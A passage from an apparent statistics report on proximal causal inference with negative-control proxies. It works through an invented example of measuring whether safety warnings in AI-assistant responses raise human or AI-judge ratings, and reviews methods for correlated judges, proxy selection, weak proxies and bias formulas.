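The company can't copy the design directly, either. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody acts on the notes, although they allow one of the two texts to influence the treatment. In the company's pipeline, the assistant, the reference model and the raters all read the request, so it influences all of their outputs. A filter score based on the request is a valid Z only if raters react to nothing else that the filter picks up.

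Later papers seem to have taken other approaches. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) mentions text features as proxies for unobserved confounders only as background. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to fill in the hidden confounder from text and tables. Adjusting for the filled-in values requires them to be close to the true ones, so the first pitfall applies here too.

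### Why two AI judges seldom make independent errors

Using models from different companies is the obvious way to get independent proxies, but it doesn't work as well as one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

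k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges, which here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same error patterns should have reached about 94%.

Valid proxies should be correlated only through U. In Kohli's data, judges still agree too often once the true answer is fixed. Within each of the three correct labels, the nine judges were equivalent to only 1.85 to 2.40 independent judges. Item difficulty doesn't explain much of this, since grouping the items into three levels of difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy.

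Judges from different companies were also correlated. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the nine judges were again equivalent to about two independent judges.

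Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Across 71 models answering multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer. Anyone building proxies therefore faces a tradeoff, because better models carry more information about U but make less independent errors.

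Judges likely share errors because they react to the same surface cues. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven judges with seven kinds of cue, such as a line claiming that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful. For four of the cues, the answer stayed identical, so any change in score came from the added line. If two judges both mark an answer down for such a line, they share an error even if their developers never shared data.

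Zhao and colleagues designed CARE to separate such shared biases from quality. They start with the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows which judges remain associated when all the other judges' scores are held fixed. They split this matrix into a sparse part, which captures direct links between a few pairs of judges, and a low-rank part, which captures a few hidden factors that affect many judges. CARE treats one of those factors as quality and the rest as confounders. For scores that don't follow a normal distribution, a second version divides the judges into three groups that are independent given the hidden factors, then recovers the factors from how scores vary together across all three groups.

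Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 small models as judges. Their best reported result was a 26.8% reduction in mean error on UltraFeedback, from 0.851 with majority voting to 0.623. A plain average of the judges had an error of 0.686, so the gain over averaging was only about 9%. Relative to older methods, CARE did worst on PKU-SAFER, the dataset nearest to a safety signal. The first version chose correctly 69.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for plain averaging. The second reached 73.1%, compared with 73.5% for an older method called MACE. It is also unclear what the judges shared on this dataset. The confounder CARE found there had a correlation of only 0.12 with length, compared with 0.49 for one it found in a set of peer reviews.

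Kohli argues that methods like CARE can't correct for correlated judges, because errors are nearly as correlated across companies as within them. This is a valid concern for the second version, which needs groups of judges that are independent given the hidden factors. But CARE doesn't sort judges by company, and it is meant to model correlation across companies. Kohli didn't test CARE. The aggregation methods Kohli did test, excluding an unstable one, closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy.

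Even a perfect version of CARE would provide only one cleaner proxy for a double negative control. A second proxy from the same pool of judges wouldn't have independent errors. It seems better to take W from people and Z from a model or metadata. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the models. That comparison is biased toward the humans because their majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as an error.

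### Searching the data for controls

A company with dozens of logged variables might prefer to let an algorithm choose its proxies. *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* (Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi, 2022) describes an algorithm that searches for "disconnected" negative controls, which are variables linked to the treatment, the outcome and each other only through U. Each can serve as either W or Z.

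DANCE tests candidates three at a time. Suppose that all relationships are linear and that one hidden U is the only link between the candidates V₁, V₂ and V₃ and the treatment. Each covariance is then the product of the two variables' dependence on U and the variance of U, so

Cov(V₁, V₃) × Cov(V₂, A) = Cov(V₁, A) × Cov(V₂, V₃).

Both sides multiply the same quantities in a different order. Statisticians call such an equation a vanishing tetrad. If V₁ also affected V₃ directly, Cov(V₁, V₃) would contain an extra term and the two sides would generally differ. The three candidates can be arranged in three ways with A and three with Y, which gives six tests, and DANCE keeps a triplet only if none of them rejects. It then estimates the effect with pairs from the surviving triplets and combines the estimates.

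In the harder of two simulated settings, 12 of 35 possible triplets were valid. With 3,000 observations, estimates from randomly chosen pairs were off by 14.6% on average, and their 95% intervals covered the true effect only 5% of the time. DANCE was off by 0.2%, with 94% coverage.

DANCE's results on real data are harder to judge. Kummerfeld and colleagues applied it to 5,735 intensive care patients to estimate how threading a catheter into the right side of the heart affects 30-day survival. From 72 recorded variables, DANCE found 43 triplets. The pair it selected most often was a history of dementia, stroke or Parkinson's disease and a history of bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The first of these very likely has a direct effect on how aggressively doctors treat a patient or on whether the patient survives.

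DANCE would tend to reject some valid controls, which matters for the invented company. The full method lets Z affect the treatment and lets W share other causes with Y, but DANCE allows neither. For example, if the filter's score makes the assistant add warnings, the score isn't disconnected, so DANCE would tend to reject it.

It can also accept bad controls when they share the same bias. Suppose three AI judges each score requests for hazard, but each score is the sum of hazard, an irrelevant feature of the writing style, and independent noise. Only hazard affects the warnings and the ratings. Let hazard and style each have a variance of 1, and let the amount of warning, A, be hazard plus noise. The covariance between any two judges is then 2 and the covariance between any judge and A is 1, so the equation above becomes 2 × 1 = 1 × 2. The three equations with Y hold in the same way. All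 six tests pass, although any two of the judges make a biased pair. The tests assume that a single hidden variable explains all the covariances, but scores with a common bias can satisfy the same equations.

*Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the search to several confounders and several treatments, still in a linear model. With two confounders, the formula needs two controls on each side, and the estimate is biased if there are fewer. Adding a fourth judge of the same kind to the three wouldn't meet this requirement, because all four scores would carry the same mixture of hazard and style. The formula's denominator would then be zero in a large sample, which would at least alert the analyst. The method assumes that the analyst knows or can estimate the number of confounders.

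*Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) and *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) address estimation when the analyst suspects that some proxies violate the required assumptions. Any of these tools would be most useful for narrowing a list of proxies that are already plausible, because passing a test is poor evidence for a proxy that has no other justification.

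### Using time order

Time order can rule out some causal links without any test. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen relied on time order when they used the previous day's deaths as a control outcome for air pollution. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy for choosing actions that earn reward, have developed the idea further. They often have to evaluate a new policy from records of someone else's decisions. If the original decision-maker knew something that isn't in the records, the recorded rewards are confounded.

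In such records, earlier observations can serve as Z and current ones as W. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an estimator that used clinical observations this way ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where naive estimators failed. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) instead assumes a separate variable related to the reward, so the recorded decisions can depend on both observed and hidden conditions.

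In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) use past and current observations to correct a confounded reward. They simulated a clinic in which a doctor chooses among three treatment intensities over nine hours. The doctor knows whether the patient is at high or low risk, but the records show only which of four health states the patient is in. A policy learned with the correction earned about 1.4% more reward than one learned without it. The corrected model also predicted the patient's state more accurately from the second step on.

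That gain is small, and their theorem doesn't support it. The theorem requires an invertible matrix relating the previous observation to the full state, which is the health state together with the hidden risk. There are four possible observations and eight full states, so the matrix isn't square and can't have an inverse. The setup therefore fails the familiar requirement that a control have at least as many categories as the hidden variable.

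Venkatesh and Malikopoulos also point out that the method fails if the hidden context is drawn independently at each step, because the past then contains no information about the current context. If the company's log consists of unrelated requests from different people, the previous request can't help predict the hazard of the next one. Time order helps only with confounders that last, such as a user's purpose or a week-long wave of attempts to misuse the assistant.

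The company could take both proxies for a user's purpose from that user's earlier conversations. Z would be the filter's score for one conversation, and W would be a person's rating of a reference answer to a request in another. If the assistant has no memory of those conversations and the raters of the current response never see them, neither proxy comes from text that influenced the response or its rating. The two proxies also come from different texts, which avoids the third pitfall. However, they capture only the part of the hazard that stays the same from one conversation to the next. If a user with no history of risky questions asks one, the earlier conversations don't reflect that change, and confounding by the part of the hazard that changed stays in the estimate.

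## Estimating the effect and testing for confounding

Once the company has chosen its proxies, it can estimate the effect of warnings with two ordinary regressions. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues described the procedure for continuous outcomes, and *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2024) extended it to counts and yes-or-no verdicts.

### The two-stage procedure

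1. Regress W on A, Z and X. Use the coefficients to calculate a fitted value, Ŵ, for every response.
2. Regress Y on A, Ŵ and X. The coefficient on A is the corrected effect.

Adjusting for the raw reference score, W, would leave some of the confounding in place. Ŵ is the average reference score among requests with the same warnings, filter score and covariates. In the linear model, this average changes in proportion to the average hazard of those requests, so holding Ŵ fixed removes the part of the rating that hazard explains.

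Here is an example with invented numbers. Let U and all the noise terms be independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and let

A = U + noise, W = U + noise, Z = U + noise, Y = 0.5A + 2U + noise.

There are no covariates, and one more unit of warnings raises the rating by 0.5. U raises both ratings here to keep the signs simple, although the company suspects hazard lowers them.

The naive analysis regresses Y on A alone. Its slope is Cov(A, Y) / Var(A) = 3/2 = 1.5, three times the true effect. For the correction, the first stage gives Ŵ = (A + Z)/3. A regression of Y on A and Z has coefficients of 7/6 and 2/3, so the formula from the section on identification gives

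7/6 − (1/3) × (2/3) / (1/3) = 7/6 − 2/3 = 0.5.

The second stage gives the same answer directly, because the average of Y at given values of A and Z is 0.5A + 2Ŵ. Other ways of using the proxies do much worse:

| Regression | Coefficient on A |
| --- | --- |
| Y on A | 1.50 |
| Y on A and Z | 1.17 |
| Y on A and W | 1.17 |
| Y on A, W and Z | 1.00 |
| Y on A and Ŵ | 0.50 |

The first stage must include A, because predicting W from Z alone would make Ŵ equal to Z/2, and the second stage would then give 1.17, the same as adjusting for Z. If U lowered both ratings by the same amounts instead of raising them, the naive slope would be −0.5 and warnings would look harmful, but the corrected effect would still be 0.5.

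### Confidence intervals

The second regression treats Ŵ as if it were a recorded variable, so the standard error that ordinary software reports is wrong. With 1,000 responses in the invented example, the reported standard error would be about 0.068, while the true one is 0.10. A "95%" interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true effect only about 82% of the time.

Bootstrapping both stages together solves this problem. The analyst draws 1,000 responses from the log with replacement, runs both regressions on them and records the corrected effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded effects form a 95% interval. If some users or raters account for many responses, the analyst should draw users or raters instead and include all of each one's responses, because those responses aren't independent.

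Liu and colleagues also give a formula for the standard error and an R package, pci2s, that calculates it. The linear version is mathematically the same as two-stage least squares for instrumental variables, so software for that method also works. In R, for example, the call is ivreg(Y ~ A + W + X | A + Z + X).

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 responses, a typical 95% interval would be 1.42 to 1.58 for the naive slope and 0.30 to 0.70 for the corrected effect. The naive interval is narrower but far from the true effect.

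### Yes-or-no verdicts

The linear procedure can work even when every variable is yes or no. In the binary log from the section on identification, the bridges were 0.1 + W without warnings and 0.15 + W with them. Both are straight lines with the same slope, so the two regressions would recover the 5-point effect exactly.

When W and Y are yes-or-no variables and a straight line fits badly, Liu and colleagues use logistic regression in both stages. The first stage predicts W from A, Z, X and Y. The analyst then sets Y to 1 for every response and calculates the predicted log-odds that W = 1. The second stage predicts Y from A, those log-odds, W and X. The first stage includes Y because the odds ratio between W and Y is the same whichever one is the outcome, so the models for W and Y must give the same value for it. For counts, such as the number of policy violations a rater finds, both stages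 use Poisson regression, and the second adjusts for the logarithm of the fitted W.

The coefficient from the logistic version is harder to interpret because it is a log odds ratio among responses with the same U and W, which doesn't translate directly into a change in the overall pass rate. The simple logistic version also assumes that warnings have the same effect on the log-odds scale at every level of hazard.

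### Testing the gap between the naive and corrected estimates

If nothing confounds the effect of warnings, the naive and corrected estimates should agree except for sampling error, so the gap between them can be used to test for confounding. In the invented example, the gap is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, which is the bias in the naive slope.

The analyst tests the gap by calculating both estimates in every bootstrap sample and recording the difference. With 1,000 responses, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 0.80 to 1.20. Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap can't replace this test, because both estimates come from the same responses and are usually correlated. Finding that only one estimate is statistically significant doesn't show confounding either.

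The single-control checks are usually more sensitive, but each detects only one of the two links that confounding requires, while the gap depends on both. In the earlier example of slang and gruesome wording, where both single checks raised a false alarm, Z would be unrelated to W in the first stage, so the analyst would find that the gap can't be estimated.

The table shows how a developer could interpret the results, provided that the proxies are valid and the bridge has the right form.

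| Gap | Corrected effect | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly not zero | Clearly positive | The log is confounded, but warnings do raise ratings. Use the corrected size. |
| Clearly not zero | Close to zero, with a narrow interval | The association comes mostly from the requests. Training the assistant to add warnings would do little for its ratings. |
| Whole interval too small to matter | Close to the naive estimate | The confounder that W and Z track does little damage. The naive estimate is more precise. |
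| Interval includes both zero and large values | Usually imprecise | The data can't settle the question. The company needs better proxies, more data or an experiment. |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because the gap is "not significant" in both. The developer should choose in advance how large a gap would matter and report both estimates whatever the test result. Switching to the naive estimate whenever the gap is not significant would produce intervals that are too narrow.

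### Air pollution and deaths in Philadelphia

After their check in Philadelphia suggested confounding, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen used both controls to correct the estimated effect of pollution on same-day deaths. Y was the square root of the day's deaths, and A was the day's pollution. W was again the previous day's deaths, and Z was the next day's pollution.

The design needed no extra data, but it works only if the confounder lasts more than a day, as a spell of unusual weather does. Since neighboring days are not independent, the researchers used standard errors that allow for correlation over time.

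| Days of earlier pollution in the adjustment | Ordinary regression | With both negative controls | p-value with controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.0084 (0.0048 to 0.0120) | 0.0045 (−0.0006 to 0.0097) | 0.085 |
| Two | 0.0078 (0.0041 to 0.0115) | 0.0046 (−0.0006 to 0.0098) | 0.084 |
| Three | 0.0079 (0.0043 to 0.0116) | 0.0046 (−0.0007 to 0.0099) | 0.092 |

The first row implies that, on a day with 121 deaths, a 10-unit rise in pollution is associated with about 1.9 extra deaths before the correction and 1.0 after it.

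The corrected effect in Philadelphia isn't significant at the usual 5% level, since all three intervals include zero, although the 2018 preprint and the version published in 2024 both describe it as significant. The data don't rule out an effect, because the interval in the first row extends to 0.0097, above the original estimate of 0.0084.

Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen based their evidence for confounding on the earlier check, not on the gap of 0.0039 between the two estimates. If the estimates were uncorrelated, the gap's standard error would be about 0.0032 and its confidence interval would easily include zero. The gap would be significant only if the correlation were above roughly 0.65. A developer who wants to claim that a correction changed an estimate should therefore calculate the confidence interval for the gap.

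The choice of proxies can change even the direction of a correction. Two analyses used the heart catheter data that Kummerfeld and colleagues also studied. Both estimated the effect on days survived, up to 30:

| Proxies | Ordinary regression | Corrected effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two blood-gas measures as Z; blood pH and red-cell share as W | −1.25 (−1.80 to −0.70) | −1.80 (−2.64 to −0.96) |
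| Blood sodium as Z; blood pH as W | −1.29 (−1.83 to −0.75) | −0.44 (−1.00 to 0.11) |

In the first row, from Liu and colleagues, the correction makes catheters look more harmful. In the second, from Shi's *An Introduction to Negative Control and Proximal Causal Learning* (2022), it removes most of the apparent harm. The ordinary estimates are nearly identical, so the disagreement must come mainly from the correction. Shi also swapped the two proxies, got −0.40, and took the agreement as confirmation of the causal graph. This is weak confirmation, because the estimates can still agree after a swap if the two proxies share an error.

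### Weak proxies

The correction divides by the coefficient on Z in the first stage. If either the filter or the reference score barely tracks hazard, that coefficient is close to zero, and small errors in it greatly change the estimate.

Sampling error changes the corrected pass rate more when the filter is weaker. In the binary log, among responses without warnings, going from a high-risk to a low-risk filter score raised both pass rates by 30 points, and the corrected pass rate was 72 − 12 × (30/30) = 60%. If sampling error made the first difference 31 points instead of 30, the corrected rate would fall only to 59.6%. But if a weaker filter separated both pass rates by 2 points, the same one-point error would give 72 − 12 × (3/2) = 54%.

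The same thing happens in the linear example. Let Z = kU + noise, so that a smaller k means a weaker filter, and leave everything else unchanged. With 1,000 responses, typical results would be:

| k | Correlation of Z with U | First-stage coefficient on Z | F-statistic for Z | 95% interval for the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 125 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 38 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
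| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 7 | −0.21 to 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | −0.89 to 1.89 |

To get an interval as narrow as the one in the first row, the company would need about 13,000 responses when k is 0.2 and about 50,000 when k is 0.1. A weak W is at least as harmful. If the reference score depended on U with a coefficient of 0.2 and the filter were strong, the F-statistic would still be about 7, but the interval would be wider, from −0.38 to 1.38.

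The F-statistic is the standard first-stage check. With a single Z, it is the square of the ratio of Z's coefficient to its standard error. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) gives the rule of thumb, from Staiger and Stock, that a value below 10 indicates a weak instrument. The threshold is only a rough guide here because it comes from instrumental variables, where the first stage predicts the treatment rather than W.

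The test must cover Z alone. Many programs print an F-statistic for all the predictors together, which can be large because A also predicts W. In the last row of the table, this overall F-statistic would be about 167, although the filter contributes almost nothing.

The intervals in the lower rows are approximate, because the usual formulas are unreliable when the denominator could plausibly be zero. The Anderson–Rubin test avoids this problem. The analyst uses it to test every candidate value of the effect and keeps those it doesn't reject. *Estimation and exclusion restrictions in clustered linear models* (2025), which concerns a related instrumental variable estimator, recommends the test because it is valid whether identification is strong or weak.

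The company could adapt this test by trying pairs of values for the effect, β, and the ratio, g, of U's influence on Y to its influence on W. If both values are right, Y − βA − gW contains only noise and is uncorrelated with A and Z. In the invented example, this happens at β = 0.5 and g = 2. The confidence set for the effect contains every β that passes the test with at least one g. If Z is very weak, the set may have no upper or lower limit, and the company then knows that it can't estimate the effect with these proxies.

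A narrow interval doesn't prove that the proxies are strong. *Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (2026), a study of methods for HIV prevention trials, warns that estimates with weak proxies can look precise while being biased, and can become less stable as the sample grows. In one of its simulations, the standard deviation of an estimate that used a weak proxy rose from 0.249 with 10,000 observations to 0.284 with a million, when it would ordinarily have shrunk to a tenth of its original size.

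*Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) developed a check of proxy strength for bridges that are combinations of several functions of the proxies. The measure of strength is the smallest singular value of a matrix containing the average products between the functions of Z and the functions of W at one level of the treatment. When this value is near zero, very different bridges fit the data almost equally well. The value depends on which functions are chosen and how they are scaled, so there is no single threshold comparable to F = 10.

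They fit each bridge with ridge regularization, which penalizes large coefficients. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates less sensitive to noise. They then construct confidence bands for how a yes-or-no treatment changes each part of the outcome's distribution. This could be useful for a safety signal, because a developer may care more about the worst-rated tenth of responses than about the average.

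In 12 simulated settings, the new bands contained the whole true curve 99.8% to 100% of the time. Bands from an older method were meant to do so 95% of the time but did so only 68.4% to 89.2% of the time. The new bands are conservative, about 20% wider than ideal 95% bands. The new theoretical limit on the bias is also much tighter than the standard one, though the abstract's description of it as "very close" to the truth is an exaggeration. In the reported example, the true bias was 11.00, the new limit was 20.97 and the standard limit was 571.75.

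### Choosing a more flexible estimator

Two linear models are a sensible place to start. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen recommend fitting a simple linear or exponential bridge function first, then more flexible ones to see whether the estimate changes. The main alternatives suit different problems.

The *generalized method of moments* is useful when the analyst can write down a formula for the bridge but can't fit it with two linear regressions. The analyst chooses a bridge b(W, A, X) with unknown coefficients, then finds the coefficients that make the residual Y − b uncorrelated with chosen functions of Z, A and X. The analyst needs at least as many functions as coefficients. With a linear bridge and the functions 1, A and Z, the method gives the two-stage estimate. If warnings may help more on hazardous requests, the analyst can add A × W to the bridge and A × Z to the functions.

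Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen tested this estimator in simulations with 500 or 1,500 observations and an effect that varied with U. They found little bias, and the 95% intervals covered the true effect 93.5% to 97.9% of the time. They also point out that Y and W can come from separate datasets. The company could buy reference ratings for one random sample of requests and safety ratings for another, as long as it recorded A, Z and X for both.

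The treatment-side bridge, which weights responses by their value of Z, suits a company that understands how its assistant chooses warnings better than how raters form opinions. Cui and colleagues combined it with the outcome bridge in a doubly robust estimator, which is correct if either bridge is correct. For the average outcome under treatment a, it is the average over all responses of

b(W, a) + q(Z, a) × (Y − b(W, a)),

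where q is the weight and the second term applies only to responses that received treatment a.

In the binary log, the correct bridge without warnings is 0.1 + W, and the correct weights are 1.11 for a low-risk score and 10 for a high-risk score. If the analyst wrongly uses a constant bridge of 0.5 but has the correct weights, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is still correct. If the bridge is correct but the weights are wrongly set to 2 for everyone, the second term averages zero and the estimate is again 0.6. With both errors, the estimate is 0.72, the crude pass rate.

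When both bridges are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so two small errors add little bias. The estimator therefore works well with machine learning methods, which seldom fit a function exactly. Analysts usually fit the bridges on one part of the data and apply them to another, then rotate the parts, so that the bridges aren't fitted to the noise in the responses they are applied to. The estimate can still be biased if the proxies violate the independence assumptions, because both bridges rely on those assumptions.

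The company's treatment is the amount of warning in a response, and the first warning may help while the fifth irritates. Ham, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Debiased inference for proximal dose-response function*, adapt the doubly robust approach to continuous treatments. Their method estimates the curve of average rating against amount of warning, and its slope at each amount, with confidence bands for both. They also provide tests of whether the curve is flat, which would mean that warnings have no average effect, and whether it is a straight line, which would support the simple two-stage model.

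If the company only wants the best amount, accuracy elsewhere on the curve matters less. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* fits a bridge, finds the amount that looks best, and refits the bridge with more weight on responses near that amount. In its experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, the reweighting improved several kinds of bridge estimator by reducing the loss from choosing the wrong amount.

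Kernel and neural estimators don't require the analyst to specify a formula for the bridge. Kernel methods, such as those in *Kernel Methods for Unobserved Confounding* (2020), build the bridge from similarities between observations. A basic version compares every observation with every other, so a log of 50,000 responses requires a table of 2.5 billion numbers, or about 20 gigabytes. Neural networks work better with large logs and complicated proxies such as text embeddings, but the analyst must choose many settings and train a new network for each question. *Coupling Generative Modeling and an Autoencoder with the Causal Bridge* trains one network on the proxies, treatments and outcomes together in an attempt to get more from limited data.

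*PROXIMALFM* (Muller, Kharel and colleagues, October 2026) introduces an estimator that removes the need for tuning. Muller, Kharel and colleagues trained a transformer on synthetic datasets from randomly generated causal models. They designed these models to satisfy the proxy assumptions and calculated the true effects by simulation. An analyst gives ProximalFM a dataset and a set of covariate values, and in a single pass it returns a probability distribution for the average effect among units with those covariates, without solving for a bridge.

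Muller and colleagues tested ProximalFM on 288 partly synthetic datasets. It performed well overall, and its advantage was clearest when confounding was strong and the proxies were weak. Two-stage estimates are least stable under those conditions, so ProximalFM could give the company a useful check on them. In the easier settings, flexible methods that ignore hidden confounding did surprisingly well when the analyst included the proxies as ordinary covariates.

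ProximalFM has several limitations for a large log of ratings. It accepts only yes-or-no treatments, so the company would have to compare responses with many warnings to responses with few. Muller and colleagues trained it on datasets of at most 2,048 observations. In the hardest setting it improved little beyond that size, while a doubly robust method kept improving and overtook it. Its intervals were too narrow on data unlike its training data, and the problem grew with sample size.

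On a physical device with a known causal structure, methods that assume no hidden confounding beat every proxy method, including ProximalFM. The test covered only 12 configurations of one simple system, with 1,000 observations each, and measured the overall average effect, which ProximalFM was not built to estimate.

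## How violated assumptions distort the result

A corrected estimate can be precise and still wrong, because its confidence interval covers only sampling error and treats the assumptions about the proxies as true. The linear example from the previous section shows how large the error can be. There, one more unit of warnings raises the rating by 0.5, the naive slope is 1.5, and two valid proxies recover 0.5. We can break one assumption at a time and put the new covariances into the estimator given earlier:

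β = [Cov(A, W) Cov(Z, Y) − Cov(A, Y) Cov(Z, W)] / [Cov(A, W) Cov(Z, A) − Var(A) Cov(Z, W)].

With valid proxies this is (1 × 2.5 − 3 × 1) / (1 × 1 − 2 × 1) = 0.5.

### Four failures in the running example

Suppose the same person rates both answers, and a cautious response makes that person more lenient toward the reference answer. Let this add 0.3A to W. Then Cov(A, W) rises to 1.6 and Cov(Z, W) to 1.3, so the estimate is

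(1.6 × 2.5 − 3 × 1.3) / (1.6 × 1 − 2 × 1.3) = −0.1.

The company would conclude that warnings lower ratings. The method wrongly treats the 0.3 as confounding and doubles it, because U affects Y twice as strongly as it affects W. The resulting estimate is 0.6 below the true effect.

Suppose instead that the raters can see the filter's score, and that seeing it adds 0.4Z to Y. Cov(A, Y) becomes 3.4 and Cov(Z, Y) becomes 3.3, so the estimate is (3.3 − 3.4) / (1 − 2) = 0.1.

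If one model produces both proxies, their errors may be correlated. An error covariance of 0.5 raises Cov(Z, W) to 1.5, and the estimate becomes (2.5 − 3 × 1.5) / (1 − 2 × 1.5) = 1.0.

The last failure comes from a confounder that neither proxy tracks. Suppose an unlogged update made the assistant write more warnings and better answers. Both proxies describe the request, so neither contains information about the update. Let this second confounder, V, have variance 1, be independent of U, and enter both A and Y with a coefficient of 1. Then Var(A) is 3 and Cov(A, Y) is 4.5, so the estimate is (2.5 − 4.5) / (1 − 3) = 1.0.

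In all four cases the corrected estimate is closer to 0.5 than the naive slope is, but other numbers can reverse this.

### What the data can reveal

With one proxy on each side, none of these failures has to leave a trace. Take the lenient rater, and define U′ = U + 0.3A. The same data then follow

W = U′ + noise, Y = −0.1A + 2U′ + noise.

If U′ were the real confounder, both proxies would be valid and −0.1 would be the true effect. When the variables are normally distributed, the two accounts imply the same distribution of data, so the company couldn't tell them apart even with a larger log. The same problem arises whenever the variables are jointly normal and Z has a nonzero coefficient in the first stage, because the fitted value Ŵ could have been the confounder, in which case the proxies would be valid.

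The analyst can learn more by adding a restriction or another proxy. In this example, only U links the filter's score to the warnings and the reference rating to the noise in Y, so either proxy could play either role. The table shows what happens if the analyst swaps the two proxies or replaces one with a new, valid proxy that has independent noise.

| Failure | Original pair | Roles swapped | New Z, same W | Same Z, new W |
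| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings affect W | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Z affects Y | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| W and Z share an error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither proxy tracks V | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Disagreement within a row shows that something is wrong, but not which estimate is correct. Outside this example, swapping can change the estimate even when the original pair is valid, as it did in the binary log. If the new proxy came from the same model as the old ones, every estimate in the third row would probably be 1.0, and AI judges from different companies often share errors too. In the last row, all the pairs give the same wrong estimate.

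### The bias formulas

Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions*, derived formulas for the bias caused by two of these failures, the shared error and the untracked confounder. They worked with a binary treatment and otherwise linear relationships. They also assumed that the treatment doesn't affect W and that Z doesn't affect Y, so the formulas don't cover the lenient rater or the visible filter score.

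The bias from an untracked confounder is proportional to its effect on the outcome and depends on how strongly it is associated with the treatment. In the running example, each unit of V raises Y by 1, and V rises by 0.5 with each unit of A when U is fixed, so the bias is 0.5. The company would make the same error if it had recorded U perfectly and missed V.

The formula for a shared error treats it as an extra hidden variable that affects Z and W but not A or Y. Cobzaru and colleagues class this as a violation of completeness, because one proxy on each side can't separate two hidden variables. When the treatment effect doesn't vary with the confounder, their formula can be rearranged into a simple rule:

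bias after correction = naive bias × s.

Here s is the share of the covariance between Z and W within a treatment group that comes from the extra variable. With two treatment groups, s is a weighted average of the two groups' shares. In the running example, U and the shared error each contribute 0.5 to that covariance, so s = 1/2 and the correction removes half of the naive bias of 1.

They also give a formula for any number of confounders and proxies. In this report's notation it is

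bias = δᵀ(I − M)γ, where M = Λ(BᵀΛ)⁺Bᵀ.

δ and γ are now vectors with one entry for each confounder, so the uncorrected bias is δᵀγ instead of the earlier γδ. The matrix M represents the part that the proxies remove. Λ contains the confounders' effects on the control outcomes, B contains their covariances with the control exposures given A and X, and ⁺ denotes a generalized inverse. If each side has as many controls as there are confounders and BᵀΛ is invertible, M equals I and the bias is zero.

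Cobzaru and colleagues applied this formula to the heart catheter data and found a negative corrected effect on survival, with a 95% interval from −2.65 to −0.94 days. They then simulated many possible sets of about five hidden confounders and widened the interval to allow for the middle 90% of the resulting biases.

| Hidden confounders | Related to X | Unrelated to X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxies track all of them | −2.67 to −0.92 | −3.36 to −0.37 |
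| Each has a 1/3 chance of being untracked | −2.67 to −0.92 | −2.91 to −0.31 |
| Chance untracked varies from 20% to 50% | −2.68 to −0.91 | −2.94 to 0.36 |
| Chance untracked varies from 20% to 80% | −2.68 to −0.91 | −2.79 to 0.55 |

They find the middle column more plausible because most hidden aspects of a patient's health should be related to the 67 covariates in the analysis. They conclude that the result is probably robust, which seems too confident. The other analysis of these patients described earlier, with blood sodium and blood pH as proxies, gave −0.44, outside every interval in the middle column. The simulations also left out cases where a proxy affects the outcome or the treatment affects a proxy, and they dropped the most extreme biases, which can be very large.

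### When the correction is worse than no correction

If the extra variable pushes Z and W in the same direction as U does, s lies between 0 and 1 and the correction always reduces the bias. If it pushes them in opposite directions, s can be negative or greater than 1. With an error covariance of −0.4 in the running example, s = −0.4 / (0.5 − 0.4) = −4, and the estimate is 0.5 − 4 = −3.5. At a covariance of −0.5, the denominator is zero and the bias is infinite.

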